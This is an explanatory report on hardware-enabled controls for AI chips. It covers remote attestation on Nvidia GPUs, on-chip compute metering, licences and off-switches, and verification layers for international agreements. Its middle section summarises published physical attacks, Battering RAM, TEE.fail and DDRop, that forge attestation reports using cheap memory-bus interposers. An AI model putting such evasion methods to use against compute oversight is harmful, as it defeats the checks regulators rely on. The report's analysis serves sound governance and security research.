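# Hardware-Enabled Safety Mechanisms on Specialized Inference Chips and Edge Devices

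## Controls built into chips and the conditions they depend on

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a control that reports on or restricts a chip's use and is built into the chip, its firmware (the low-level software that operates the chip) or its enclosure. Researchers in AI governance have proposed chips that would prove to a remote regulator which software they are running, count the computation they perform, confirm which country they are in, or stop working unless an outside party renews their permission to operate.

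Controls built into chips rely on AI's need for physical hardware. Advanced models require very large amounts of computation, or "compute", which is easier to govern than data or algorithms for three reasons, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). Large training runs need buildings and draw enough power for outsiders to detect them, governments can keep advanced chips from buyers they distrust, and engineers can count the operations.

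Most of the designs assume a large data center processor that works with thousands of others to train a new model. But models also run on chips that only run models, on chips that cloud companies design for themselves, and on laptops and phones. Whether a mechanism designed for training processors also works in these other settings depends partly on what the chip is doing in each.

### What an accelerator does

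An accelerator is a chip built to do the arithmetic of neural networks quickly. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most common kind. A neural network is essentially a list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and nearly all the computation is multiplying inputs by those weights and adding the results. This computation is usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. The processor has to fetch the weights from memory before it can use them. On large data-center chips, this is usually high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked beside the processor.

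Training sets a model's weights. The chips run a batch of examples through the model, measure the error, adjust the weights to reduce it, and repeat. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes hundreds or thousands of accelerators doing this for weeks or months, through thousands or millions of updates. The chips must constantly exchange results, so they need fast links to one another.

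Inference is the use of a trained model to produce output. Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and they run inference in two phases. In the first, called prefill, the chip reads the prompt and can process all its tokens together. It fetches each weight from memory once and applies it to every token, so the chip's arithmetic speed limits how fast prefill runs. In the second phase, called decoding, the chip generates the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. It has to fetch the weights again for every new token and does very little arithmetic with each weight, so decoding speed is limited by memory bandwidth, the number of bytes the chip can read from its memory per second.

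A chip running a language model can use far less of its arithmetic capacity when writing an answer than when processing a prompt. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights, stored in one byte each, and runs on a chip that reads 3.5 trillion bytes and performs 1,000 trillion operations per second, figures close to those of Nvidia's H100. Each token requires about two operations per weight, or 140 billion in total. A prompt of 2,000 tokens therefore takes about 0.28 seconds of arithmetic, compared with 0.02 seconds to read the weights once. When the chip writes an answer for a single user, it must read the weights again for each token. It can do this only 50 times a second, so it produces at most 50 tokens a second, although its arithmetic units could handle about 7,000. Even at full speed, it uses less than 1 percent of its arithmetic capacity. Operators recover much of the lost capacity by serving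 many users at once, because the chip can then use each reading of the weights for all of them. Still, a monitor that looks for heavy arithmetic, as in training, could misclassify a chip as nearly idle when it is writing answers all day for one user.

Inference also needs far less communication between chips than training does. Shavit points out that this is why someone with a copy of a model's weights can run it on consumer GPUs.

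### The controls

A root of trust is a small protected part of a chip that holds secret keys and checks the first software the chip loads. The manufacturer builds the keys into the silicon, and the chip runs only firmware with a valid signature. The other controls generally depend on this one, because an owner who can replace the firmware can make the chip report anything.

Remote attestation is a signed statement from a chip that identifies the running hardware and software to a remote party. It is often paired with a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor whose code and data the machine's owner cannot read or change unless the protection fails. Nvidia's H100 has both.

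Usage metering means measuring a chip's work, in operations, time, energy or output, so that its owner cannot falsify the count. Preventing falsification is the hard part. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and power, but Ansari notes that Nvidia designed them for debugging and that anyone who can use the firmware interface can access them.

A compute licence is a signed permission that lets a chip perform a set amount of work or run for a set time. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design in which thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip each check independently for a current licence. Each block reduces its allowance as the chip works and halts the logic it guards when the allowance reaches zero.

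A location check uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. If the answer comes back within one millisecond, the chip cannot be more than about 150 kilometers from the server.

### Where the proposals came from

Under Shavit's proposal, firmware would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory, and the chip's owner would store a transcript of each training run, consisting of the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and retrain parts of the model to check that each snapshot came from a run the owner had declared. Inspectors need to know how many chips exist for the sample to be meaningful, so chip-producing countries would track every chip from the factory. The design would make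 discovery of a forbidden run likely within months, but it would not stop the run while it was happening.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data-center AI chip. Its main concern was smuggling, because the United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China but has little control over a chip once it has left the country. The module would block the chip from operating unless its firmware was valid and up to date and, where the rules required an operating licence, that licence was current. A user could also make claims about a training run, such as how much computation it took, that another party could verify without seeing the data. CNAS argued that much of this technology already existed in commercial products, such as the iPhone, which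 blocks the installation of unauthorized applications.

The same year, RAND, the policy research organization, published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, which contains two more specific designs that Ansari describes. Under "Offline Licensing", a GPU whose licence runs out drops to 1 percent of its normal performance. Under "Fixed Set", a chip can communicate at high speed only with an approved group of other chips, so a buyer cannot connect chips from many small purchases into one large training cluster. Fixed Set is therefore mainly a control on training, and a model that fits on one approved group of chips would run there as before.

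Later designs move more of the decision-making onto the device. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (FlexHEG, 2025) proposes a second processor that sits with the AI chip inside a sealed enclosure and inspects the instructions and data that pass in and out.

### The five conditions

All of these proposals make assumptions about chips and their users. The five most important concern reach, scale, measurement, resistance and contact.

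Reach means that the chips come from a few makers and that a regulator has power over those makers. The most advanced chips meet this condition. CNAS observed that a small number of allied countries account for the whole supply chain, and Ansari writes that three companies, TSMC, Samsung and Intel, dominate the manufacture of advanced processors. However, reach does not extend to chips already sold. Shavit acknowledged in 2023 that buyers held hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many of them without the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to retrofit or even find them.

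The scale condition is that the dangerous use requires many chips. A regulator can then monitor a few large clusters and tolerate some leakage, because a handful of untracked chips cannot do much. Shavit's framework explicitly depends on this condition. It does not cover small training runs or the use of copied weights on consumer hardware, and Shavit argued that enforcing rules on those at the hardware level would mean policing people's personal computers, which would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds." The condition already holds less well for training. Ansari cites startups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, and notes that adapting an existing model typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used to train it originally.

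Measurement is the requirement that what a chip can report tracks what matters. A chip can count operations, but the count does not show whether they serve a harmful purpose. As Shavit wrote, training a model for social benefit and training one for criminal misuse require the same hardware. In training, the total count gives a rough indication of how capable the model will be, but even that may be too coarse. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that a model's total training FLOPs, or the split between training and inference, provides little information about whether a state is keeping to an agreement, and that a verifier needs evidence about individual workloads. The count is even less informative for inference, because reading long documents and writing malicious code can require the same number of operations.

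Resistance means that the chip can withstand attacks by its own owner, who has physical access to it and can take as long as necessary. Most commercial security instead protects a machine's owner from outsiders, or a cloud company's customers from one another. CNAS acknowledged that manufacturers do not typically design today's features to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

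Finally, the chip needs contact with someone outside, either to communicate with them or to renew its permission. This contact can be infrequent. Shavit's inspectors could collect the logs by hand, and an offline licence needs only an occasional new key. But a regulator cannot withdraw a permission that never expires, or use a log as evidence if nobody collects it. Contact also creates political problems, because whoever renews the licence can refuse to do so.

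### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari, a computer engineer at the University of Chester, surveyed the proposals published from 2022 to 2026 and consolidated them into 20 mechanisms: seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. Ansari uses "hardware-level" broadly, to include measures that act on chips from outside, such as export controls. Ansari also graded each mechanism's readiness on a four-level scale, giving several mechanisms more than one grade because they have an easy version and a hard version.

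| Grade | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Cloud companies' billing records; classifying workloads when the operator cooperates; coarse power monitoring; analysis of trade data; physical inspection; cloud companies refusing customers; export controls; legal duties to report large training runs; controls on chipmaking equipment |
| Near-term | Needs engineering, no basic research | Classifying workloads when the operator tries to hide them; identity checks on cloud customers; location checks by timing; chip registries; attestation on existing commercial features; outside limits on cluster size; full production controls |
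| Requires R&D | Plausible, no working prototype | On-chip metering; attestation of AI workloads; proof of training; FlexHEG; attestation that withstands states; tamper-resistant location hardware; off-switches; remote disablement; licences that the hardware enforces |
| Speculative | Concept only | Training runs that start only when several parties sign; on-chip limits on networking |

Cloud companies, customs offices and inspectors carry out the measures in the top row, which require no new chip features. Controls that would be built into the chip first appear in the second row and are concentrated in the third.

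According to Ansari, a national regulator can manage with the mechanisms in the upper rows because it has legal power over the companies involved and can compel them to hand over records. A treaty among rival states lacks that power, so it needs metering, proof of training, FlexHEG-style verification and off-switches, together with inspections and supply-chain controls. The first four still require R&D. The mechanisms a treaty most needs are therefore the least mature, which Ansari calls a structural mismatch.

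The time needed to develop and deploy secure chips makes the mismatch worse. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate hardware security, and that the new chips would take another four years to spread widely enough. Using both estimates, Ansari puts the total at six to eight years or more. The mechanisms' reach depends on chipmaking staying concentrated, but that concentration may erode by about 2032 in Ansari's pessimistic scenario and by about 2036 in the optimistic one. Those dates are illustrative and deserve little weight. The grades also call for caution, because they are one author's reading of published work, without an expert panel or access to chip companies' private work. The lack of prototypes is easier to establish. Ansari found that, as of April 2026, nobody had fabricated either FlexHEG or the embedded off-switch, or tested one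 against a physical attack.

Ansari's survey also finds that mechanisms for governing inference are "almost entirely absent from the current literature." Developers increasingly make models more capable by letting them compute for longer when they answer. Most of the proposed meters would not count this extra computation because they would record only the total used in training.

### Whom the chip has to withstand

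How much resistance a chip needs depends on who is attacking it, and Ansari separates attackers into three tiers. The lowest tier consists of companies that want to avoid a fee or a reporting duty. They mostly attack the system's logic by modifying firmware where the checks are weak or rearranging a workload so that it looks like something else. Signed firmware and a properly enforced root of trust can in principle stop them, and high-end accelerators already have some form of both.

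The middle tier consists of well-funded groups that operate where the authorities leave them alone. They can buy equipment to extract secret keys from tiny variations in a chip's power use, or to disturb the voltage just as the chip checks its licence. Ansari doubts the embedded off-switch would withstand attacks by these groups. Its published design allows about 40,000 transistors for each security block, and experience with smartcards and payment terminals suggests that the usual defenses against such attacks would need more than that.

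The top tier consists of states, whose laboratories can open a chip, probe its circuits and rewire them with a focused ion beam. The work is slow and done one chip at a time, so doing it to thousands would be prohibitively expensive even for a state. Ansari considers a compromised supply chain more dangerous, because a flaw inserted during design or manufacturing reaches every chip in the production run.

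No chip is likely to keep out the top tier of attackers indefinitely, so it matters whether a chip is tamper-proof or tamper-evident. A tamper-proof chip defeats an attack, while a tamper-evident chip may be breached but will show marks that an inspector can find later. Ansari argues for the tamper-evident standard and compares it to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which cannot physically prevent a country from diverting nuclear material but can make it hard to do so unnoticed. CNAS had also recommended starting with tamper-evident chips, for places where occasional inspection is possible, and moving to tamper-proof ones later to reduce the need for inspection.

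The lower standard is much easier to engineer, but it depends on inspectors who know where the chips are and are allowed to examine them. It is reasonable to require this of a data center with 50,000 accelerators, but not of 50,000 households with one laptop each.

### Heim's caution and the proponents' reply

Lennart Heim has co-written much of the literature on governing AI through compute and thinks the general approach is important. But his joint papers that Ansari draws on are much more reserved about controls inside the chip.

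One argument against relying on controls built into chips is that cloud companies offer a simpler route. Heim and colleagues judged it "highly feasible" for these companies to give regulators the usage data they already collect for billing, and to cut off customers who break the rules. They judged detailed verification of workloads through trusted execution environments to be impossible for the time being unless someone looks directly at the customer's code or data. Girish Sastry, Heim and others called remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative" and warned that each year developers can reach a given level of performance with less, cheaper and more scattered compute, which would weaken any mechanism that takes most of a decade to arrive. Heim, Markus Anderljung and Haydn Belfield also cautioned that intrusive measures could infringe civil liberties, and that central control over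 compute could entrench the power of those who already have it.

Proponents answer that rules will not bind the actors who matter unless compliance can be assured. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) argues that unless governments can be confident that no credible effort could break the rules, the race to release more powerful systems first will keep shaping their decisions. The Institute for Progress essay *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* argues that the hardware can protect privacy, because a developer who can use it to prove that a model passed a safety evaluation does not have to open its files to an inspector. CNAS likewise argued that on-chip governance needs no secret monitoring or back doors, and that regulators could change the rules through software updates. To address the concentration of power, the FlexHEG designers suggest licences that require approval from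 a majority of a defined group of governments.

The reply on privacy works well for attestation, where the owner chooses what to prove. It works less well for licensing, because whoever renews the licence can shut the machine down even if they see little of what it does. All of these answers also describe chips that nobody has made yet, so they don't resolve Heim's point about feasibility. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), which supports the approach, lists robust protection against tampering and the variety of chip designs among its open problems.

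Heim's alternative is limited too, because it works only where a cloud company stands between the regulator and the user. Ansari notes that it does not cover hardware on the customer's own premises at all. A workstation under a desk has no cloud provider that could be asked for billing records, so the chip itself is one of the few places where a control could go.

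## Attestation on Nvidia's data-center GPUs

Nvidia introduced a trusted execution environment for GPUs in 2023 with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) describes Hopper as the first GPU family to have one. Nvidia designed the feature for cloud customers, not regulators. A hospital, for example, can process patient records on a rented GPU without letting the cloud company read them. The industry calls this confidential computing. The feature is the best available test of remote attestation because it already ships on the kind of chip most governance proposals are written for.

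To provide this protection, the GPU needs an Intel or AMD server processor that can run a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a software-defined computer that shares a physical server with others. A confidential one keeps its memory encrypted with a key that the server's operator does not have. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The customer's program starts inside the confidential virtual machine and sends work to the GPU.

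### From the factory key to the signed report

Nvidia publishes only an outline of the design. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed much of the rest for the H100 from patents, Nvidia's open-source drivers and intercepted messages between the driver and the chip.

Nvidia burns a unique secret key into each GPU at the factory. Only a small security processor on the chip can read the key, and nobody can change it later. Nvidia also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU.

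When the GPU starts, code fixed in the silicon checks Nvidia's signature on the first piece of firmware before running it. That firmware checks the next piece, and so on. The GPU also measures its firmware by computing hashes, short fingerprints that change if any part of the firmware changes. It combines some of these hashes with the factory secret to derive a second key for signing reports, so different firmware would produce a different signing key.

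The GPU and the driver inside the virtual machine then agree on a shared secret and derive 44 keys from it for the channels between them. Data sent to or from the GPU passes through ordinary memory that the server's operator can read, so the sender encrypts or signs it first. A counter that advances with each message prevents the operator from replaying an old one.

A firewall blocks the operator from the GPU's protected memory and from nearly all its control registers. When Gu and colleagues scanned the registers, 7.94 percent of locations returned a value with the protection off and 0.02 percent with it on. They could not tell what the 1,042 locations that still returned a value do, because Nvidia does not document them. They also found that some information about commands travels unencrypted, so an operator could track the commands and might be able to repeat or reorder them.

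Before sending any work, the customer has a verifier check the GPU. The verifier is a program that usually runs inside the confidential virtual machine, and it proceeds as follows:

1. It collects a chain of five certificates that links the GPU's signing key to Nvidia's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, so a compromised driver cannot substitute a false one.
2. It asks an online Nvidia service whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.
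3. It sends the GPU a random number and receives a signed report that includes the number, which shows that the report is new. The report contains 64 records, each with the fingerprint of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting.
4. It checks the signature, reads the driver and firmware versions from the report, and downloads Nvidia's signed reference files for those versions.
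5. It compares the fingerprints with the reference values. If any differ, the GPU is not in the expected state. If all of them match, the customer can let the GPU accept work.

A customer can also send the evidence to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service. Nvidia runs this service in an attested enclave (another name for a trusted execution environment) and returns a signed result that other parties can check.

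According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 does not encrypt its high-bandwidth memory or the traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both. Encrypting NVLink traffic matters for large models, which need several GPUs that constantly exchange data.

### What the report proves

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists everything a verified report establishes, including the hardware model, a unique chip identifier, and the driver and firmware versions. The list also covers whether secure boot is on and debugging is off, whether the measurements match the reference values, and whether the certificates are valid and unrevoked. A successful check therefore shows that a genuine Nvidia GPU is running known firmware in its protected configuration.

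None of the report's claims covers what the GPU is running, so the report does not identify the model, the customer or the purpose. If two H100s have the same driver and firmware, and one runs a model that reads medical scans while the other runs a model that writes malicious code, their reports could differ only in the chips' identifiers and the random numbers.

### Attesting to a workload

A remote party needs a second report, from the server's processor, to learn which software is using the GPU. The processor measures the software that loads when the confidential virtual machine starts, and signs the result. The remote party compares this measurement with the expected value for an approved software image, and combines the processor's report with the GPU's.

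The remote party can then use the result to decide whether to release a secret. Nvidia documents a setup in which a verifier checks the evidence before releasing secrets such as the keys to encrypted software images. A developer could use the same method to keep a model's weights encrypted everywhere except inside approved software. A regulator could also approve an inference program that loads only weights with a particular fingerprint, so that the processor's measurement would indirectly identify the model.

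This works only if someone has examined the approved software and the software restricts what its user can do. If the image lets the user log in and run any program, its measurement doesn't show which program the user chose. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's system, notes that the hardware protects the environment and not the program running inside it. Even a strict image's measurement doesn't show the user's purpose, because an approved chatbot can help with both legitimate research and fraud.

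Attestation may also fail to establish which machine is answering. A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden studied the protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted internet connection. The team tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented an attacker from diverting the connection to another machine, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The affected systems include the one Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp. A regulator could face the same problem if an operator answered its questions from a compliant server while doing the real work on another.

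### The cost in speed

The protection slows inference only slightly if the software is well configured. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares performance on the same workloads with the protection on and off, using one server with eight B200 GPUs.

| Workload | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, with patched software | Under 1 percent |
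| Inference on four GPUs | About 1.5 percent |
| Inference on eight GPUs | About 3 percent |
| Inference with unsuitable software or settings | 30 to 40 percent |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10 to 13 percent |

A protected GPU does arithmetic at almost full speed, but encrypting its communication with the processor and other GPUs slows it down. Each command to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer, which adds up because generating one token can require many commands. In a simulated step with 181 commands, the protected GPU took 2.41 times as long as an unprotected one when the processor sent the commands individually, but only 1.04 times as long when the software bundled them. Training slows down more because its GPUs exchange so much data. In terms of speed, attestation therefore suits inference better than training, which most governance proposals were designed to control.

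Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company, so they have an interest in reporting a low overhead, although they note that Nvidia also reports a low single-digit overhead. They did not measure how long attestation takes or the overhead of encrypting traffic between separate servers.

### Physical attacks on the server

In 2025 and 2026, researchers repeatedly defeated the protections of Intel's and AMD's server processors with cheap equipment and physical access to the machine. According to Intel's documentation, trust in the GPU depends on the processor's trusted execution environment, so an attacker who breaks the processor's protections can undermine an Nvidia GPU's without breaking into the GPU itself.

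One of these attacks, Battering RAM, used a $50 device to read and alter protected data on Intel servers and to insert back doors into protected virtual machines on AMD servers. KU Leuven (2025), where some of the researchers work, warned that maintenance staff or a government surveillance program could carry it out without leaving a trace. The device worked only with DDR4, an older type of server memory.

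In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of attack to DDR5, the type of memory in current servers. They built their equipment for less than $1,000 from secondhand and hobbyist parts, whereas earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. They extracted an attestation key from an Intel server that had every security update, and could then sign false reports for software running without protection. By combining such reports with an Nvidia attestation from a different computer, which they presented as their own, they passed Nvidia's attestation while running GPU workloads outside any protected environment.

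A third attack, DDRop, followed in September 2026 (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026, *DDRop*). The researchers spent $159 on parts for a device that someone can install in minutes. The device interfered with protected virtual machines on current Intel and AMD servers. On Intel's TDX, it also let the researchers replace the measurement of a virtual machine they controlled with that of a legitimate one, so a machine with a back door could pass as trusted. Two months later, The Hacker News (2026, *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*) reported further attacks on AMD's system, one of which also produces forged attestation reports.

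The manufacturers have not disputed that these physical attacks work. According to The Hacker News (2025), Intel, AMD and Arm all responded to Battering RAM by saying that physical attacks were outside their products' threat model, the set of attacks a product is meant to resist. Intel repeated that position in *TEE.fail* (2025), its response to the attack of that name. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it did not plan any mitigation.

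A fix would be difficult in any case. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot correct the weakness in existing processors with an update, because it lies in the memory-encryption hardware. AMD is adding protection against physical tampering to some products (Amir, 2026, *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*), but these appear to be its Versal programmable chips, not its server processors or GPUs.

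### When the owner is the party under inspection

The manufacturers' position is reasonable for the customers they had in mind. Confidential computing protects a cloud customer from the cloud company's software and most of its employees, but still relies on the company not to attack its own hardware. The AMD primer states explicitly that the design trusts the company as the physical host of the machine but not as the operator of the software. Many customers can accept this because a cloud company that attacked its customers' servers would risk its business.

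De Meulemeester and colleagues list ways an attacker might get access to a server, including corrupt technicians, tampering during delivery and legal compulsion. When a regulator is checking the cloud company itself, the company needs none of these because it owns the servers. It also has a motive to attack them if a false report would hide a forbidden use.

Cryptocurrency networks already have this problem. Some let anyone join with a computer on their own premises if it passes attestation. Chuang and colleagues examined BuilderNet, which uses TDX to assemble blocks of transactions for Ethereum and handles millions of dollars a month. They showed that a dishonest operator could extract secrets and profit by trading ahead of other users without detection. Attestation was supposed to constrain the machine's owner, as it would be in a governance scheme.

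These attacks also weaken the case for accepting chips that are only tamper-evident. Ansari's argument depends on inspectors finding marks after a breach, but the Battering RAM researchers' university says their attack need not leave any. Ansari also expected the cost of opening chips one by one to deter even states from attacking thousands of them. The server attacks don't require opening the chips. A data center with 50,000 GPUs, eight to a server, has 6,250 servers. At the researchers' price, DDRop parts for all of them would cost about $1 million before labor, a tiny fraction of the cost of the GPUs.

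One response is to establish who controls the machine. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, argues that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic as of 2026 and proposes that organizations sign certificates for the unique identifiers of their processors. A customer could then confirm in about five milliseconds that a report came from a machine in a trusted location, such as a major cloud company's guarded data center. But the design assumes that attackers cannot reach the organization's machines, so it does not help a regulator who suspects the organization itself. A version for governance would need inspectors to issue the certificates and control physical access to the servers, which is much more intrusive than reading a signed report.

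### Six layers of verification

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp, Heim and colleagues (2025) consider how rival states could check one another's compliance with rules on large-scale AI, which they define as the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. They accept that the chip cannot do all of the verification, and propose six largely independent layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own.

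| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features on the chip | The chip keeps trustworthy records of its activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems; states may distrust the supplier |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted compare traffic between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chip |
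| Analog sensors | Trusted computers rerun samples of declared work, while power meters and other sensors help account for the rest | Unsolved technical problems; probably needs separate trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | Accomplices may lie successfully |
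| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, intercepted signals and cyber operations | Other parties cannot easily check the findings |

States could start the last three with relatively little preparation. Baker and colleagues judge that a determined state could probably get around the first three until researchers make substantial progress on a list of open problems. For the chip itself, these are:

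- checking whether a finished chip matches its published design, by comparing a scan of its physical layout with the design code;
- developing openly published and thoroughly vetted designs for secure boot, confidential computing and tamper-proofing;
- getting those designs into the leading AI chips;
- identifying a workload's code, and the location of its models and data, even when the operator tries to disguise them.

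Outside the chip, someone must also design and manufacture, or find, suitable network taps and analog sensors, build tamper-proof enclosures for servers, and set up small computing clusters that rival states can secure jointly.

Nvidia's existing system would not satisfy a rival government even if nobody could attack it physically, because of the first two problems on the chip list. The government would have to trust an American company's undocumented design and that company's control of the root certificate. Scanning the chip would not help much without a published design to compare it with.

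Using several layers makes sense because an operator would have to defeat all of them at once. But the layers are not fully independent, because the three technical ones all need hardware that the operator cannot secretly alter, and the three human ones all depend on insiders or leaks. Small deployments would also escape several layers, since a model that fits on one GPU produces little traffic between chips to tap, and a two-person company has few potential whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues deliberately exclude activity on that scale.

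### How the case meets the five conditions

The main strength of Nvidia's attestation is its reach, because one company makes the GPUs, installs their keys and controls the certificates, and only Intel and AMD supply the server processors for the systems described here. But Nvidia GPUs older than Hopper have no trusted execution environment, and owners of newer ones can switch the protected mode off and use the GPU normally. Attestation therefore restricts nothing unless a law requires the reports and penalizes owners who fail to produce them. A rule aimed at Nvidia would also not cover the AI chips that Google and Amazon design themselves.

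The protocol works the same way for one GPU as for thousands because each GPU has its own key. But it can only confirm facts about GPUs that their owners present. It cannot reveal an undeclared data center, so a regulator would still need a register of chips or another way to find one.

The contact condition is easy to meet in a data center, which is permanently online. The verifier needs current reference files and revocation lists, and both come from Nvidia. Intel offers a verifier that runs on the customer's own premises, but it still gets this information from Nvidia. This gives Nvidia some power over which software owners can use, though only if they use attestation. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* tells users whose driver or firmware version has been revoked to switch to another.

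How well the protection works depends on the attacker. It is useful against a cloud company's remote administrators, but physical attacks require equipment costing only $50 to $1,000. Even Ansari's lowest tier of attackers, companies trying to avoid a fee or a reporting duty, could afford that. Some of these companies would lack the skill or be unwilling to risk prosecution, but a regulator could not assume the same about a state or a company with billions of dollars at stake.

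The protected mode certifies the GPU's firmware, but it can also make the GPU's work harder for a regulator to measure. Asad and Grunseid found that it disables Nvidia's tools for tracing that work and restricts the GPU's precise timers, because both could leak a customer's data. This hides much of the GPU's activity from outside observers, so a meter would have to run inside the protected environment.

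## Designs for metering computation on the chip

Researchers have proposed three main ways to build a meter that a chip's owner could not falsify. The first uses the embedded off-switch's security blocks, the second uses flexHEG's sealed processor, and the third and cheapest reuses the performance counters GPUs already have.

All three mainly count operations. A large training run would produce a high count, but ordinary use of a model can produce the same total.

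### Allowance blocks

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, the researcher James Petrie gives each security block a random-number generator, a circuit that checks digital signatures, a counter that holds the allowance, and a piece of the chip's essential logic, such as an adder or a switch that routes data. The authorizer, perhaps a regulator, holds a private key for signing licences. The block contains only the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot create one. The cycle works as follows:

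1. When the chip powers on, every allowance is zero and the guarded logic does not work.
2. Each block generates a random number. A controller on the chip collects these numbers and sends them to the authorizer, probably through the chip's owner.
3. The authorizer signs a licence that is valid only for that number, so the owner cannot use it twice.
4. The block checks the signature and adds a set amount to its allowance.
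5. The block subtracts one for each operation and halts its logic at zero.

The chip stops by default because an authorizer cannot reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown, shielded location.

An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic beside them. The main design also stores no secret on the chip, so attackers cannot extract a key by measuring the chip's power use. They could still try to disturb the voltage during a signature check. But thousands of blocks help only against attacks that someone must repeat on each block. A flaw in their common design would affect them all, and a thief with the authorizer's private key could issue unlimited licences. Petrie suggests mixing several block designs on each chip, requiring several parties to sign licences, and using different keys for different batches of chips. Ansari also sees a weakness in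 leaving the blocks exposed across the chip with no tamper-proof boundary around them.

### The guarantee processor

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the flexHEG design, in which an enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and an open-source "guarantee processor". Sensors detect attempts to open the enclosure, for example through changes in a conductive mesh. The device then wipes its secret keys and can permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

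The guarantee processor can require a periodic licence that specifies the oldest firmware the chip may run. An owner with a three-month licence can ignore a new rule for up to three months. Shorter licences would shorten that delay but create more work for the owner. Licences can arrive by any channel, so the chip does not need an internet connection.

A meter for large training runs has to add up work across many chips without counting any of it twice. If one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back, a running total on the first chip would reach 5,000 instead of 3,000. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes that each device keep a log with a separate entry for every chip that contributed to its data. The device attaches this log to everything it sends. The receiving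 device adds any new entries and, for chips already in its log, keeps the higher count. A log covering a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes.

Outside data creates a loophole, because a developer could stop a run at the limit and bring the half-trained model back in as new data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor vouch for outside data or that the system delay it. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a three-month delay, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷. Small amounts of data could enter immediately if the device logged them. A chatbot would rely heavily on this exception, because every prompt is outside data.

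The design's two weak points are its enclosure and its count of operations. Petrie and Aarne judge that states can probably break into the best current enclosures. Enclosing AI chips is especially hard because each chip can give off up to 1,200 watts of heat and technicians need to replace failed parts. The counting scheme works only if the device already has a count of the operations its chip has performed. The device would have to get that count from the chip's performance counters, instructions or power use, although it could check some of the chip's work by recomputing a random sample of results.

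### Existing performance counters

The H100's counters track instructions and traffic on the chip's external connections, as well as operations, memory accesses and power. Ansari describes a RAND proposal to add logic that stops the count at a maximum set by a licence. Renewing the licence would raise the maximum. The licensing part is not new, since companies already sell processors with features that customers pay to unlock.

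Software under the owner's control reads the counters, so the owner could report invented values or replay values recorded during permitted work. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) says that a trustworthy system would need a tamper-resistant path from the counters, signed readings that nobody can replay, and attestation of the monitoring software.

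| Design | Licence cycle | Estimated overhead | Development time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowance blocks | Licences lasting about a day, each tied to a new random number | 0.5 percent of the chip's area for 10,000 blocks on an H100 | "Years", with no detailed estimate |
| FlexHEG | Periodic licences, which can also force firmware updates | About 3 percent of an H100's computing power to encrypt traffic between GPUs, or 11 percent for traffic with its memory | 2 to 4 years if added to existing hardware; 3.7 to 7.9 years if built into new chips, including the time they take to replace old ones |
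| Existing counters | None today; a licence could set a maximum count | No measurable slowdown for basic readings; detailed profiling makes a program take 13 to 54 times as long | No separate estimate |

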